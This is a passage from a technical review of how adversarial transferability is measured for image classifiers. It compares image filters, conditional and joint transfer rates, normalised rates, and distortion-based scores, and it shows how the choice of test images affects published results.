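*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses a stricter filter. The paper divides by the whole dataset, which contains only 500 images that every source and target system gets right when clean. The stated purpose of this filter is to avoid counting existing errors as attack successes. It is one of four controls meant to isolate genuine transfer, along with a smaller perturbation limit, targeted attacks, and tests between ordinary and adversarially trained versions of the same network.

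In one study that used this filter, seven attacks computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% to 2.2% of the images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which draws on the same 2017 competition images without such a filter, every untargeted attack scored at least 38.4% on the adversarially trained network. The filter doesn't explain the whole gap, because the perturbation limit was 4/255 in the first study and 16/255 in the benchmark, and the networks may differ too.

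The filter also seems to have been incomplete in the paper's experiment on purifiers, which process an image to remove perturbations before it reaches the classifier. The classifier alone is right on all 500 clean images, but with a purifier in front its accuracy falls to between 87.0% and 97.8%. The 500 images probably had to pass only the classifier without a purifier. Some purifiers add random noise, which could make an image pass the filter on one run and fail on the next, but a simple averaging filter (87.0%) and JPEG compression (89.4%) also lower accuracy, and they always give the same output for the same image.

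How much this matters depends on the strength of the attack. If clean errors stay wrong, the all-image error rate E exceeds the target-correct rate by

$$E - r = (1-a)(1-r)$$

which is close to the full clean error for a weak attack and close to zero for a strong one. With the purifier ContrastDiff, the clean error is 4.6%. An ordinary iterative attack that ignores the purifier has a reported success rate of 5.0%, so nearly all of its successes could be old mistakes. The paper's own attack, which takes purification into account, reaches 58.0%. Removing the clean errors would lower that only to about 56%, so the paper's main finding, that attacks transfer between purifiers, doesn't depend on them.

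### Different images for different targets

A drawback of the target-correct filter is that each target gets its own set of images. In *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), a white-box study, the filter keeps 766 of 1,000 ImageNet images for a ResNet-50 and 800 of the same 1,000 for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The two sets must share at least 566 images, but up to 234 of the transformer's 800 could be images that the ResNet-50 got wrong.

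This tends to count against the more accurate model. In the ranking example, suppose that Target 2 is right on all 600 images that Target 1 gets right, and on another 200 that are harder. The attack might overturn 60 of the shared images on each target, and 140 of the extra 200 on Target 2. Target 2 then has a target-correct rate of 25% against Target 1's 10%. The two are equally robust on the 600 shared images, so the difference comes entirely from the 200 that Target 1 got wrong before the attack. Target 2 also labels 60 more images correctly than Target 1 after the attack.

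The same two target-correct rates would also result if the attack overturned 150 of the 600 shared images and 50 of the extra 200 on Target 2, in which case Target 2 really would be more fragile. Counting only the 600 shared images distinguishes the two cases, because Target 2's rate is then 10% in the first and 25% in the second.

The first case is realistic only if the stronger model is right almost everywhere the weaker one is, and the extra images are easy to attack. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) supports the first condition. It measured, for pairs of models drawn from 66 ImageNet models, how often the less accurate model was right on an image that the more accurate one got wrong. This happened less often the more accurate the stronger model was. The second condition is plausible because images that a model labels with little confidence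 tend to transfer more easily.

### What a panel-wide filter removes

A panel-wide filter gives every source and target the same images, so any two entries in a results table are directly comparable. Liu et al. and Rozsa et al. used one as early as 2016. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) uses a looser form, with 1,000 validation images that its models classify with nearly 100% accuracy.

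One weak model can remove a large part of the dataset, since the share of images that every model classifies correctly can't exceed the accuracy of the worst model in the panel. Each added model can only shrink the set further. Two papers with different panels therefore measure transfer on different images, even if both start from the same validation set.

*Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) used seven models: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers. All seven correctly labelled 19,025 (38%) of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only these images removes those that are hard for at least one model, and they call the result a best-case analysis.

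The 38% is still far more than independent errors would leave. If models made their mistakes independently, the share of images that all of them get right would be the product of their accuracies. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives 75.6% as the average accuracy of 66 ImageNet models. Seven models at that level would all be right on

$$0.756^7 \approx 0.14$$

or about 7,000 of the 50,000 images. The true product for Ozbulak's panel is probably lower still, because AlexNet and SqueezeNet are much weaker than average. For independent errors to leave 38%, the seven accuracies would need a geometric mean of about 87%.

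The gap shows that the models' mistakes fall largely on the same images, and the same is true of pairs of models. If two models with 75.6% accuracy made errors independently, both would be right on 57% of images. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* reports that two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong about 25 percentage points more often than they would be if their errors were independent. For two models with 75.6% accuracy, that raises the share of images both get right to roughly 70%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) also found that networks agree very closely in their errors, including networks from different architecture families.

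A panel-wide filter discards fewer images than the accuracies alone would suggest, but the images it keeps are easier than a random sample because every network classifies them correctly. Meding (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, found that every model tested was right on 46.0% of the validation images and that every model was wrong on another 11.5%. Clear differences between models appeared only after both groups were removed, whereas a panel-wide filter keeps only images from the first group.

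An attack can still reveal differences between models on these easy images. But the resulting rate applies to images that all the models recognise, and it probably understates transfer on ordinary photographs that some models barely classify correctly.

### A filter that covers some of the models

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared more than 20 transfer attacks on about 5,000 validation images. They randomly chose five images per category from those that four convolutional networks (Inception v3, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19) all classified correctly. Although the validation set has 50 images in each category, several categories had fewer than five that all four networks got right.

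The filter didn't cover every target. Zhao and colleagues also tested a vision transformer and a range of defences, which misclassified some of the chosen images before any attack. Their success rate is the share of adversarial images that the target gets wrong, so for these targets it includes errors that were there before the attack. The filter removes such errors only for the four convolutional networks, and the same results table contains both kinds of rate.

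Unlike many papers, this one reports each target's clean accuracy on the chosen images, so readers can make the correction themselves. The table below makes it for images computed on ResNet-50 with PGD, a standard iterative attack. The last column assumes that any image a target gets wrong before the attack is still wrong after it.

| Target | Clean accuracy | Reported success rate | Correct predictions overturned |
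|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 94.7% | 21.2% | 16.8% |
| Adversarially trained network "AT" | 77.8% | 22.1% | about 0% |
| Adversarially trained network "AT2" | 77.0% | 61.2% | 49.6% |

AT's clean error is 22.2%, so the attack caused no net increase in its errors, while the undefended vision transformer lost about one in six of its correct predictions. Yet the reported rates make AT look slightly easier to fool than the transformer, so the ranking reversal from the invented example also occurs in published data. AT2 has almost the same clean accuracy as AT, but the attack overturned about half of its correct predictions, so clean errors explain AT's score but not AT2's.

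All but one of the other attacks score between 21.7% and 26.0% on AT, close to AT's error rate on clean images. This makes it more likely that clean errors also explain the similar floor just below 40% in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The exception is RFA, which computes its images on a source model that is itself adversarially trained. It reaches 62.0%, so transferred images can still fool AT often.

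### What the attacker can know

Another objection to filtering on the target is that no real attacker could do it. In the deepfake study's setting, the attacker sees none of the target's parameters, gradients or predictions while making the images, so they can't tell which fakes the target would have caught. The researcher applies the filter only afterwards.

The target-correct rate is still valid, but it can't predict how many of an attacker's images the target will misclassify. Someone who spreads fake pictures benefits from every fake that a detector accepts, including those it would have accepted without any perturbation. In the 1,000-image experiment, an attacker who submits every image gets 620 errors, but a forecast based on the target-correct rate would be 476.

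A real attacker could apply the source-correct filter, because the attacker has full access to the source. But an attacker who only wants errors has little reason to apply it. In the invented experiment, the filter removes 200 images, and the target gets 164 of them (82%) wrong after the attack, compared with 57.0% of the images that remain. The filter is more useful to a researcher, who wants to know whether the perturbation caused the source's error and can't learn that from an image the source already got wrong.

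## Counting only the images that fooled the source

The both-correct rate excludes clean errors but does not account for whether the attack fooled the source. In the invented 1,000-image experiment, both models classify 620 clean images correctly. The attack fails to fool the source on 62 of these, though the target misclassifies 6 of the 62. Calling those 6 cases transfer, or the other 56 failures of transfer, is doubtful because there was no success on the source to carry over. The conditional transfer rate drops all 62 images, while the joint transfer rate keeps them in the denominator but never counts them as successes.

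### Conditional and joint rates

Let K be the set of images that both models classified correctly when clean and on which the attack fooled the source. As before, W is the set of images that the target misclassifies after the attack, and n is the total number of images.

$$\text{conditional} = \frac{|W \cap K|}{|K|} = \frac{279}{558} = 50.0\%$$

$$\text{joint} = \frac{|W \cap K|}{n} = \frac{279}{1000} = 27.9\%$$

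Both rates count the same 279 successes. The joint rate is also a product of three shares:

$$\frac{620}{1000} \times \frac{558}{620} \times \frac{279}{558} = 0.62 \times 0.90 \times 0.50 = 0.279$$

The first factor is the share of images that both models label correctly, the second is the attack's success rate against the source on those images, and the third is the conditional rate. A joint rate of 27.9% could come from much weaker models and an attack that always transfers, since 0.31 × 0.90 × 1.00 is also 0.279.

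Gu and colleagues call the conditional form the most popular measure of transfer, but papers attach different conditions to it. In Gu and colleagues' own formula, Q/P, the only condition is that the adversarial image fooled the source. Kurakin and colleagues also require that the source classified the clean image correctly, and the definition of K above requires that both models did.

Some papers report both a conditional and an unconditional rate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) gives the share of source successes that also fool the target, along with the target's plain error rate. For its targeted attacks, *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) divides successes on the source by all attempted inputs, and successes on the target by successes on the source. Multiplying these two rates gives the target's successes as a share of all attempted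 inputs, so an attack with 50% success on the source and an 80% transfer rate works on the target for 40% of attempted inputs.

### Two definitions of the joint kind

*TRS* (2021) proposes a way to train an ensemble, a group of models that work together, so that an attack on one member is less likely to fool the others. It defines transfer image by image. For a source F, a target G, a clean image x with true label y and an adversarial version x′, the indicator equals 1 only if all four of these hold:

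$$F(x) = y, \quad G(x) = y, \quad F(x') \neq y, \quad G(x') \neq y$$

The joint rate is the probability, over all inputs, that this happens. For targeted attacks, the last two conditions are instead that both models output the attacker's chosen label.

The theorems in *TRS* make the dependence on accuracy explicit. One gives a lower bound on the targeted transfer rate, which starts from the attack's assured success rate on the source and subtracts both models' clean error rates. Other terms in the bound depend on the perturbation size, how smoothly the models' losses vary and how closely their gradients align. With the invented experiment's clean error rates of 20% and 30%, subtracting the errors alone would lower the bound by 50 percentage points.

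This matters less in the setting the theory addresses. *TRS* concentrates on well-trained models with low clean error, and its experiments use the small images of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If both models label nearly every clean image correctly and the attack nearly always fools the source, the first two factors in the product are close to 1 and the joint and conditional rates are almost equal.

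Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, first define transfer as the implication that if the source's label changes, the target's does too. In formal logic, an implication is true whenever its first part is false, so an image that fools neither model would count as transferable. For their calculations, they instead use an indicator that equals 1 only if both labels change. On the 620 images that both models classify correctly when clean, a changed label is an error, so both definitions are easy to compare with the conditional rate.

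| Rule | Images counted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implication, read literally | 341 | 620 | 55.0% |
| Conditional rate | 279 | 558 | 50.0% |
| Both labels change | 279 | 620 | 45.0% |

The 341 images are the 279 transfers plus the 62 on which the attack failed against the source. Katzir and Elovici avoided the problem in practice because every image they tested had already fooled the source, and in that case the three rules give the same result. But a paper that applies the implication to a weaker attack could get a higher rate simply because the attack fails against the source more often.

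### Whether conditioning isolates transfer

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* criticises the joint rate, which *TRS* uses, for mixing transfer with model accuracy and attack strength. The thesis's own experiment supports this criticism. It trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks and limited how strongly each layer could amplify a change in its input. Tighter limits made the individual networks more robust, so attacks fooled the source less often. That alone lowers the joint rate, even if the images that do fool the source transfer more readily. The thesis used the conditional rate and found that transfer between the networks rose as the limits tightened.

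Dividing by the number of source successes keeps the transfer rate from scaling directly with the attack's strength, but that strength still affects which images are counted. Suppose all clean predictions are correct on 1,000 images, of which 300 are easy to attack and 700 are hard. Among the images that fool the source, 60% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones transfer.

| | Fragile source | Robust source |
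|---|---|---|
| Easy images that fool the source | 300 | 300 |
| Hard images that fool the source | 700 | 100 |
| Of all these, also fool the target | 320 | 200 |
| Conditional rate | 32% | 50% |
| Joint rate | 32% | 20% |

The conditional rate rises by 18 points, although neither kind of image transfers more readily than before. It rises because the denominator for the robust source contains mostly easy images. This could explain some of the rise in the thesis.

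The thesis also offers a theoretical reason for the rise that doesn't depend on any filter. If each model's loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, then the two models' average losses on images perturbed by at most ε differ by no more than 2Lε plus the difference in their average losses on clean images. A smaller L therefore keeps the models' losses closer together. But the losses can be close whether the attack works on both models or fails on both, so the inequality supports greater similarity between the models but doesn't establish greater transfer. Computing the rate only on images that fool the source at every limit would show whether the rise is real or comes from a change in which images are counted.

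### How two attacks can change places

Counting only the images that fooled the source can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Suppose two attacks use the same source and target on 1,000 images, both models label all the clean images correctly, and every adversarial image that fools the target also fools the source.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the source | 950 | 500 |
| Fools the target | 380 | 300 |
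| Conditional rate | 40% | 60% |
| Joint rate | 38% | 30% |

Attack A causes 80 more errors on the target, but Attack B's conditional rate is 20 points higher. The ranking reverses whenever A's proportional advantage over B is larger on the source than on the target. Here A fools the source 1.9 times as often as B but the target only about 1.27 times as often.

Neither rate shows which attack makes the more transferable perturbations. Suppose A also fools the source on all 500 images where B does. A might transfer on 300 of them, as B does, and on 80 of its other 450. The two attacks would then have equal rates on the shared images, and A's lower conditional rate would come entirely from the 450 images on which B failed to fool the source. But A might instead transfer on 100 of the shared images and 280 of the others, in which case B would be much better on the shared images. A's rate on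 those 500 images could be anything from 0% to 76%. Katzir and Elovici point out that different test images can give vastly different transfer rates for the same two models. A filter that depends on the attack selects different test images for each attack, so a fair comparison needs the images on which both attacks fooled the source.

Selection might also help explain why FGSM transferred better than iterative attacks in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues. FGSM often fails on its source, and it may succeed mainly on images that are easy to attack on any network. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the source network's parameters, but they did not test the idea.

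Their filtered and unfiltered results partly show how the filter affects the comparison between attacks. Across the twelve pairs of different networks, FGSM leads the basic iterative attack by 10 to 21 points with the filter and by 1 to 10 points without it, so much of that lead depends on the filter. FGSM still leads the least-likely attack by 17 to 25 points without the filter, so image selection can't account for that difference.

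Selection is also a minor concern when Kurakin and colleagues compare perturbation sizes. Doubling ε from 8 to 16 steps increased the number of images that fooled the source by less than 1%, while the number of those that transferred grew by more than 20%. The denominator hardly changed, so the conditional rate rose because more images transferred.

### Limits from published totals

Many papers report the error rates of the source and the target but not which images fooled both. A reader can still work out limits on the conditional rate. Let s be the share of adversarial images that the source gets wrong, t the share that the target gets wrong, and o the unknown share that both get wrong. The conditional rate, which is the share of source errors that transfer, is then o/s.

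The overlap o can't be larger than s or t. It also can't be too small. The share of images that at least one model gets wrong is s + t − o, which can't exceed 1, so o must be at least s + t − 1. It can't be negative either. Dividing these limits by s gives

$$\frac{\max(0,\, s+t-1)}{s} \;\leq\; \frac{o}{s} \;\leq\; \frac{\min(s,\, t)}{s}$$

In the TransferAttack benchmark, Wang and colleagues report both s and t for 1,000 images, so each tenth of a percentage point is one image. The table below shows the limits for four attacks on ResNet-50, with VGG-16 as the target. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum, so each step also uses earlier gradients.

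| Attack | ResNet-50 wrong | VGG-16 wrong | Both wrong | Share of source errors that transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 999 | 579 | 578–579 | 57.9–58.0% |
| I-FGSM | 996 | 365 | 361–365 | 36.2–36.6% |
| GRA | 975 | 846 | 821–846 | 84.2–86.8% |
| FGSM | 492 | 546 | 38–492 | 7.7–100% |

For MI-FGSM, at most one of VGG-16's 579 errors can be on an image that ResNet-50 still labels correctly, so the filter changes almost nothing. For FGSM, the two models' error counts add up to 1,038 on 1,000 images, so at least 38 images must fool both models, and as many as 492, all of the source's errors, could.

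The range can be no wider than (1 − s)/s. If the attack fools the source on 95% of images, the published totals determine the conditional rate to within about 5 points. At 80% the range can be 25 points wide, and at 50% it can run from 0 to 100%.

Given this uncertainty, MI-FGSM's published lead over FGSM on VGG-16, 57.9% to 54.6%, could well reverse on the conditional rate. FGSM would lead if at least 286 of its 492 source errors transferred. If the two networks' errors were unrelated, about 269 would transfer. Networks tend to make mistakes on the same images, so 286 or more is quite plausible.

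Both published figures are error rates over all images, so the limits apply to Gu and colleagues' Q/P and not to the stricter rate based on K. Suppose that VGG-16 misclassified 100 of the clean images, including every one that ResNet-50 misclassified, and that all 100 stayed wrong under MI-FGSM. The attack would then have caused 479 errors among the 900 images that both networks originally got right, and the conditional rate would be about 53% instead of 58%. The narrow range in the table therefore removes doubt about the overlap after the attack, but doesn't account for earlier errors.

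The choice between counting all images and counting only source successes matters most for attacks that often fail on their source, such as one-step attacks, attacks on adversarially trained sources and many targeted attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested two targeted attacks that disrupt a network's internal features, using 500 images and a perturbation limit of 16/255. BFA produced the chosen label on 27.0% of images for its ResNet-50 source and 0.8% (4 images) for ConvNeXt-B, while P2FA reached 64.4% and 1.4% (7 images). P2FA has the higher transfer rate when all images count. If every image that succeeded on ConvNeXt-B also succeeded on the source, BFA has the higher rate among source successes, at 3.0% to 2.2%. However, 4 and 7 successes are too few to support either ranking.

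### Dividing by a direct attack on the target

A transfer rate can also be low because the target is hard to fool by any means. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* corrects for this with the normalised transfer attack success rate, or nTASR:

$$\text{nTASR} = \frac{\text{success on the target of images made on the source}}{\text{success on the target of images made on the target itself}}$$

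nTASR divides by the same attack's white-box success rate on the target, while the conditional rate divides by its success rate on the source. A transfer rate can be low because the target is hard to fool even with white-box access, which nTASR corrects for, or because the attack often fails on the source, which the conditional rate corrects for. The paper reports nTASR only when its denominator isn't zero.

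Gu and colleagues describe an earlier ratio of this kind, which Liang and colleagues proposed in 2021. For each image, it divides how far the target's output shifts under a perturbation made on the source by how far it shifts under a perturbation made on the target. A perturbation can therefore contribute even if the label stays the same.

The table below compares two targets, ConvNeXt-B and the vision transformer ViT-B, for images made on a ResNet-50. All three models had adversarial training, and the perturbation limit is 4/255. The last column is one published rate divided by the other.

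| Attack | Target | Success of transferred images | Success of a direct attack | nTASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ViT-B | 8.4% | 42.0% | 20% |
| PGD | ConvNeXt-B | 1.4% | 14.2% | 10% |
| OPS | ViT-B | 9.0% | 17.4% | 52% |
| OPS | ConvNeXt-B | 0.8% | 4.4% | 18% |

With PGD, transferred images fool ViT-B six times as often as they fool ConvNeXt-B. After normalisation the ratio is only about two, because ViT-B is also much easier to attack directly. nTASR was designed for this comparison and is informative here.

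nTASR works badly for comparing attacks, because an attack can score higher simply by being weaker when run directly on the target. PGD and OPS transfer to ViT-B at almost the same rate, 42 and 45 images out of 500, but the nTASR of OPS is more than two and a half times as high. OPS is much worse at attacking ViT-B directly, so its transfer rate is divided by a smaller number.

Small denominators also make the ratio unstable. The 18% for OPS on ConvNeXt-B is 4 successes out of 22, and a fifth would raise it to 23%. The effect is more extreme in the paper's tests with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the target. PGD transferred on 2 of 500 images and P2FA on 3, but direct attacks on the target succeeded on 161 images for PGD and 10 for P2FA. The resulting nTASRs are 1.2% for PGD and 30% for P2FA, about a 24-fold difference, although the transfer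 counts differ by only one image.

A larger perturbation limit increases the denominators and narrows the gap between the attacks. At 16/255, the nTASR from ResNet-50 to ViT-B is 54% for PGD and 74% for OPS. Raising the limit more than doubled PGD's nTASR, so normalisation doesn't make results at different limits comparable.

The transferred images can fool the target on different photographs than the direct attack does, so the ratio is not a share of the direct attack's successes, despite its name. It can also exceed 100%. In the paper's tests of systems that answer questions about pictures, images made on a system with the visual encoder TeCoA fooled a system with the encoder SimCLIP 34.8% of the time, compared with 33.2% for images made directly on the SimCLIP system. The direct attack is evidently not the strongest possible, so its success rate is not an upper limit for transferred images.

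Using one strong direct attack as the denominator for every transfer attack would remove the advantage that weak attacks get. With PGD's 42.0% as the common denominator on ViT-B, PGD scores 20% and OPS 21%, which reflects their nearly equal transfer rates.

### Success against distortion

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, argue that the success rate is not a sufficient measure of transfer, whichever images it counts. If the source is robust and the target is fragile, an attack has to make a large change to fool the source, and a change of that size will fool the target almost regardless of its direction. The success rate is then high because the perturbation is larger than the target required. If the source is fragile and the target is robust, the perturbations can be too small to fool the target, and the low success rate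 is little evidence of whether their direction was useful.

Their method keeps the direction of a perturbation and varies its length. The attack on the source supplies a direction for each image, and a search finds the shortest step along it that fools the target. They measure the length as distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale. If x has N pixel values, the distortion is

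$$d = \frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Plotting the share of images fooled at or below each distortion gives a curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%. A better transfer attack has a curve that rises at smaller distortions.

They place this curve between two others for the same target. One comes from white-box attacks on the target. The other comes from black-box attacks that use no source model and instead submit thousands of altered images to the target, seeing only the label it returns. The score is the area between the transfer and black-box curves, divided by the area between the white-box and black-box curves. Their formula for a finite set of images sorts the distortions first, but sorting doesn't change a sum, so the score reduces to three averages:

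$$T = \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{black-box}} - \bar{d}_{\text{transfer}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{black-box}} - \bar{d}_{\text{white-box}}}$$

A score of 1 means that the transfer attack needs the same average distortion as the white-box attack, and 0 means that it needs the same as the black-box attack. If the white-box average were 1 and the black-box average 9, a transfer attack that needed 5 would score 0.5, and one that needed 11 would score −0.25. Like nTASR, the score accounts for the target's robustness. But its reference attacks are the same for every transfer attack, so weakness against the target can't raise an attack's score.

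Maho and colleagues used 48 ImageNet models and 100 validation images that every model labelled correctly. For each target, they excluded sources from the same architecture family, which left about 45. The main results below cover three transfer attacks. DI randomly resizes and pads the image at each step, TAIG combines gradients from several versions of the image, and DWP removes some of the source network's weights to avoid overfitting to it.

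| How the attacker chooses the source | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| By attack success rate | −0.21 | −0.24 | −1.14 |
| By the proposed score, FiT | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best source for each image | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

With a randomly chosen source, all three attacks need more distortion on average than an attack that uses no source. Choosing the source by success rate makes the result slightly worse, which is direct evidence that success rates can be misleading. But with DI and an ensemble of three sources, selection by success rate did better than random selection, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.43.

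FiT multiplies an estimate of how similar the source is to the target by an estimate of how little distortion the source's perturbation needs to fool the attacker's remaining models. The attacker estimates similarity by submitting 200 ordinary images to the target. For DI, FiT recovers most of the best source's advantage, and with three sources it reaches 0.64. Even with many candidates, the leading source was best on only about 60% of images.

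On two photographs in the paper, DI needed distortions of 5.6 and 6.9 with the best source and 35.9 and 33.3 with random sources. With the worst sources it needed 87.8 and 128.7, which left the pictures unrecognisable. An attack held to the usual limit of 16/255 can't produce a distortion above 16, so the random and worst sources would both count as failures. The distortion measure distinguishes between them, but this is of little practical use to an attacker who needs the change to stay hard to see.

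It can also have a large effect on the score, because an average is sensitive to extreme values. In the earlier example with a score of 0.5, suppose the transfer attack needed a distortion of 5 on each of 100 images. Changing one of these distortions to 128.7 would raise the average to about 6.2 and lower the score to 0.35. Extreme images probably contribute to the negative averages but don't fully explain them. For one target that Maho and colleagues plotted in full, a randomly chosen source had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the black-box attack.

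The measure takes a lot of computation. Maho and colleagues ran four white-box and three black-box attacks on every target and kept the smallest white-box distortion and the smallest black-box distortion for every image. Each black-box attack used 2,000 queries, so the three needed 6,000 queries per image and target, or 28.8 million for 100 images and 48 targets. The white-box attacks also require full access to the target, which a researcher can arrange but a transfer attacker doesn't have.

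The transfer curve has its own hidden assumption that an oracle reveals the exact step length at which the target fails. An attacker who can query the target could estimate this length with a few queries, but one who can't must choose it in advance and accept some failures. The curve still covers that case, because its height at the chosen distortion is an ordinary success rate, with distortion instead of ε as the limit. Drawing the curve requires only the search along each direction, without the seven reference attacks.

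## How much the choice of images matters

Two researchers can use the same models, attack and counting rule and still report different transfer rates because they attacked different images. Ozbulak and colleagues published the main study of this effect in 2021. They attacked all 19,025 ImageNet validation images that passed their panel-wide filter, whereas most researchers attack only a sample, so they could compare the images with one another.

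### Transfer counts for 19,025 images

They computed adversarial images on each of their seven models and tested them on the other six, giving 42 source-target pairs. They used three attacks: PGD, MI-FGSM and CW, which Carlini and Wagner designed to find small perturbations. They limited perturbations to 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255. Each attack aimed at a random wrong class and could try up to five classes. An image counted as transferring if the target model gave any wrong label at any step of the attack, which can count more images than testing only the finished image.

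For one attack, let x'_i be the adversarial image made from x on model i, let f_j be the label that model j predicts, and let y be the true label. The image's transfer count is

$$C(x) = \sum_{i \neq j} 1[f_j(x'_i) \neq y]$$

and lies between 0 and 42. The three attacks produced 825,005 transfers in total: 535,775 with MI-FGSM, 173,542 with PGD and 115,688 with CW. Each attack had 42 × 19,025 = 799,050 chances, so the overall rates were 67%, 22% and 14%.

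An image transferred on an average of about 14.5 of the 42 pairs per attack, over the three attacks. But 585 images averaged fewer than 5 transfers and 1,743 averaged more than 25. Luck can't explain a spread that wide. If the images were interchangeable and the 126 tests on each one independent, an image's average count would have a standard deviation of at most 1.8, and a count of 25 would be almost six standard deviations above the mean. The tests aren't fully independent, because six of them share each attack run. But even if those six always agreed, only about 1% of images would average more than 25, compared with the actual 9%.

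Ozbulak and colleagues then looked for images whose predicted labels change without any attack. They added two kinds of random noise and, separately, shifted every pixel value by the same amount, which they call a change in contrast. They called an image fragile if any of these changes altered the label that any of the seven models gave it. They found that 9,615 images were fragile and 9,410 were not.

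The definition of a fragile image depends heavily on the weakest models. According to the supplement by Ozbulak and colleagues, Gaussian noise changed SqueezeNet's label on 7,027 images, or 73% of the fragile group, but changed the label of the large vision transformer ViT-L on only 544. Fragile images still transfer more often than other images, even between the stronger models.

| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, fragile | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, others | ViT-B to ViT-L, fragile | ViT-B to ViT-L, others |
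|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 23.7% | 3.7% | 21.9% | 6.5% |
| PGD | 44.2% | 14.2% | 59.1% | 29.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 81.9% | 54.9% | 74.7% | 52.6% |

Across all 42 pairs, PGD succeeds in about 36% of cases on fragile images and 9% on the others. These averages are approximate because the published counts for the two groups add up to about 3% more than the published total. In the table, the ratio between the groups is largest for CW, the weakest attack, and smallest for MI-FGSM. Image choice may therefore matter even more, in relative terms, at the usual limit of 16/255, where attacks succeed less often.

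### Why uncertain predictions transfer

Attacking every image on every model takes a lot of computation, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a less computationally intensive way to identify the easy images. They divided the second-highest class probability that a model assigns to the clean image by the highest. This ratio, q, is close to 1 when the two probabilities are nearly equal and close to 0 when the highest is much larger. Its correlation with the transfer count was 0.58 for PGD, 0.57 for CW and 0.42 for MI-FGSM. One minus the highest probability had a similar correlation, 0.61 for PGD. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for about a third of the variance in transfer counts.

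The likely explanation is distance to the decision boundary, where the model's label changes. A classifier turns its raw scores z into probabilities proportional to e^z, so the two highest scores determine q:

$$q = \frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1}} = e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}, \qquad z_1 - z_2 = -\ln q$$

A ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a score gap of 0.7, and a ratio of 0.01 to a gap of 4.6. The label changes once a perturbation closes the gap. In a linear classifier with weight vectors w₁ and w₂ for the two classes, the shortest perturbation that does so has length

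$$\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\lVert w_1 - w_2 \rVert}$$

so an image with a high q is close to the boundary. Liu and colleagues found that different networks have boundaries in similar places, so an image near the source's boundary is probably near the target's as well, and a perturbation that isn't ideal for the target can still push it across. In a deep network the denominator varies from image to image, and q therefore tracks distance only loosely. For PGD, the correlation between q and the length of the smallest perturbation that transferred was −0.64.

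*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) uses the same link between score gap and distance for adversarially trained classifiers. It attacks 500 random images to find the score gap that best separates robust predictions from vulnerable ones, then estimates accuracy under attack on a much larger test set from the score gaps alone. The attacks are white-box, so the result supports the link but doesn't test transfer.

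Katzir and Elovici are more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can practically predict whether a given adversarial image will fool a specific target without knowing that model's internal parameters. Ozbulak and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong for images with extreme values of q. When PGD images made on ViT-L were tested on AlexNet, 88.2% of those in the highest tenth by q transferred, compared with 1.7% in the lowest tenth. From ViT-B to ViT-L, the figures were 72.8% and 27.5%, so a guess based on q would be wrong more than a quarter of the time even at the extremes. Ozbulak and colleagues also don't specify which model they used to compute q, and a transfer attacker could compute it only for the source model.

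### What the 12.5-point gap shows

For the study's best-known result, Ozbulak and colleagues picked 1,000 of their images at random, computed the transfer rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. The gap between the lowest and highest rates was as large as 12.5 percentage points. They chose 1,000 because it seemed to be the most common sample size in published studies. Wang and colleagues still used 1,000 images in 2026. Ozbulak and colleagues concluded that even random sampling can produce conflicting results.

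Random sampling alone would produce a gap of this size. The standard error measures how far a sample's rate typically falls from the rate in the whole pool. At a transfer rate of 50%, it is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. Among 10,000 draws, the highest rate will on average be about 3.85 standard errors above the mean and the lowest equally far below it, so the expected gap is 7.7 standard errors, or about 12 points.

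A more exact calculation also takes the size of the pool into account. If n is the number of images in a draw, N the number in the pool and p the pool's transfer rate, then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The 12.5-point gap is for PGD attacks transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, where the average rate was 44.7%. At that rate, the standard error is 1.53 points and the expected gap is 11.8 points.

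The formula does not depend on how much the images differ in difficulty, because each image has already either transferred or not before the draws, and only the share that transferred affects the result. Suppose that every image in one pool had a 44.7% chance of transferring, while in another pool 44.7% of the images were certain to transfer and the rest were certain not to. Repeated draws from either pool would give practically the same gap. The 12.5-point gap is therefore no evidence that images differ in difficulty, although the fragile split and the spread of transfer counts are strong evidence that they do.

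The figure also overstates how much two studies' results are likely to differ, because it compares the most extreme of 10,000 draws. Two draws picked at random would differ by about 1.7 points on average.

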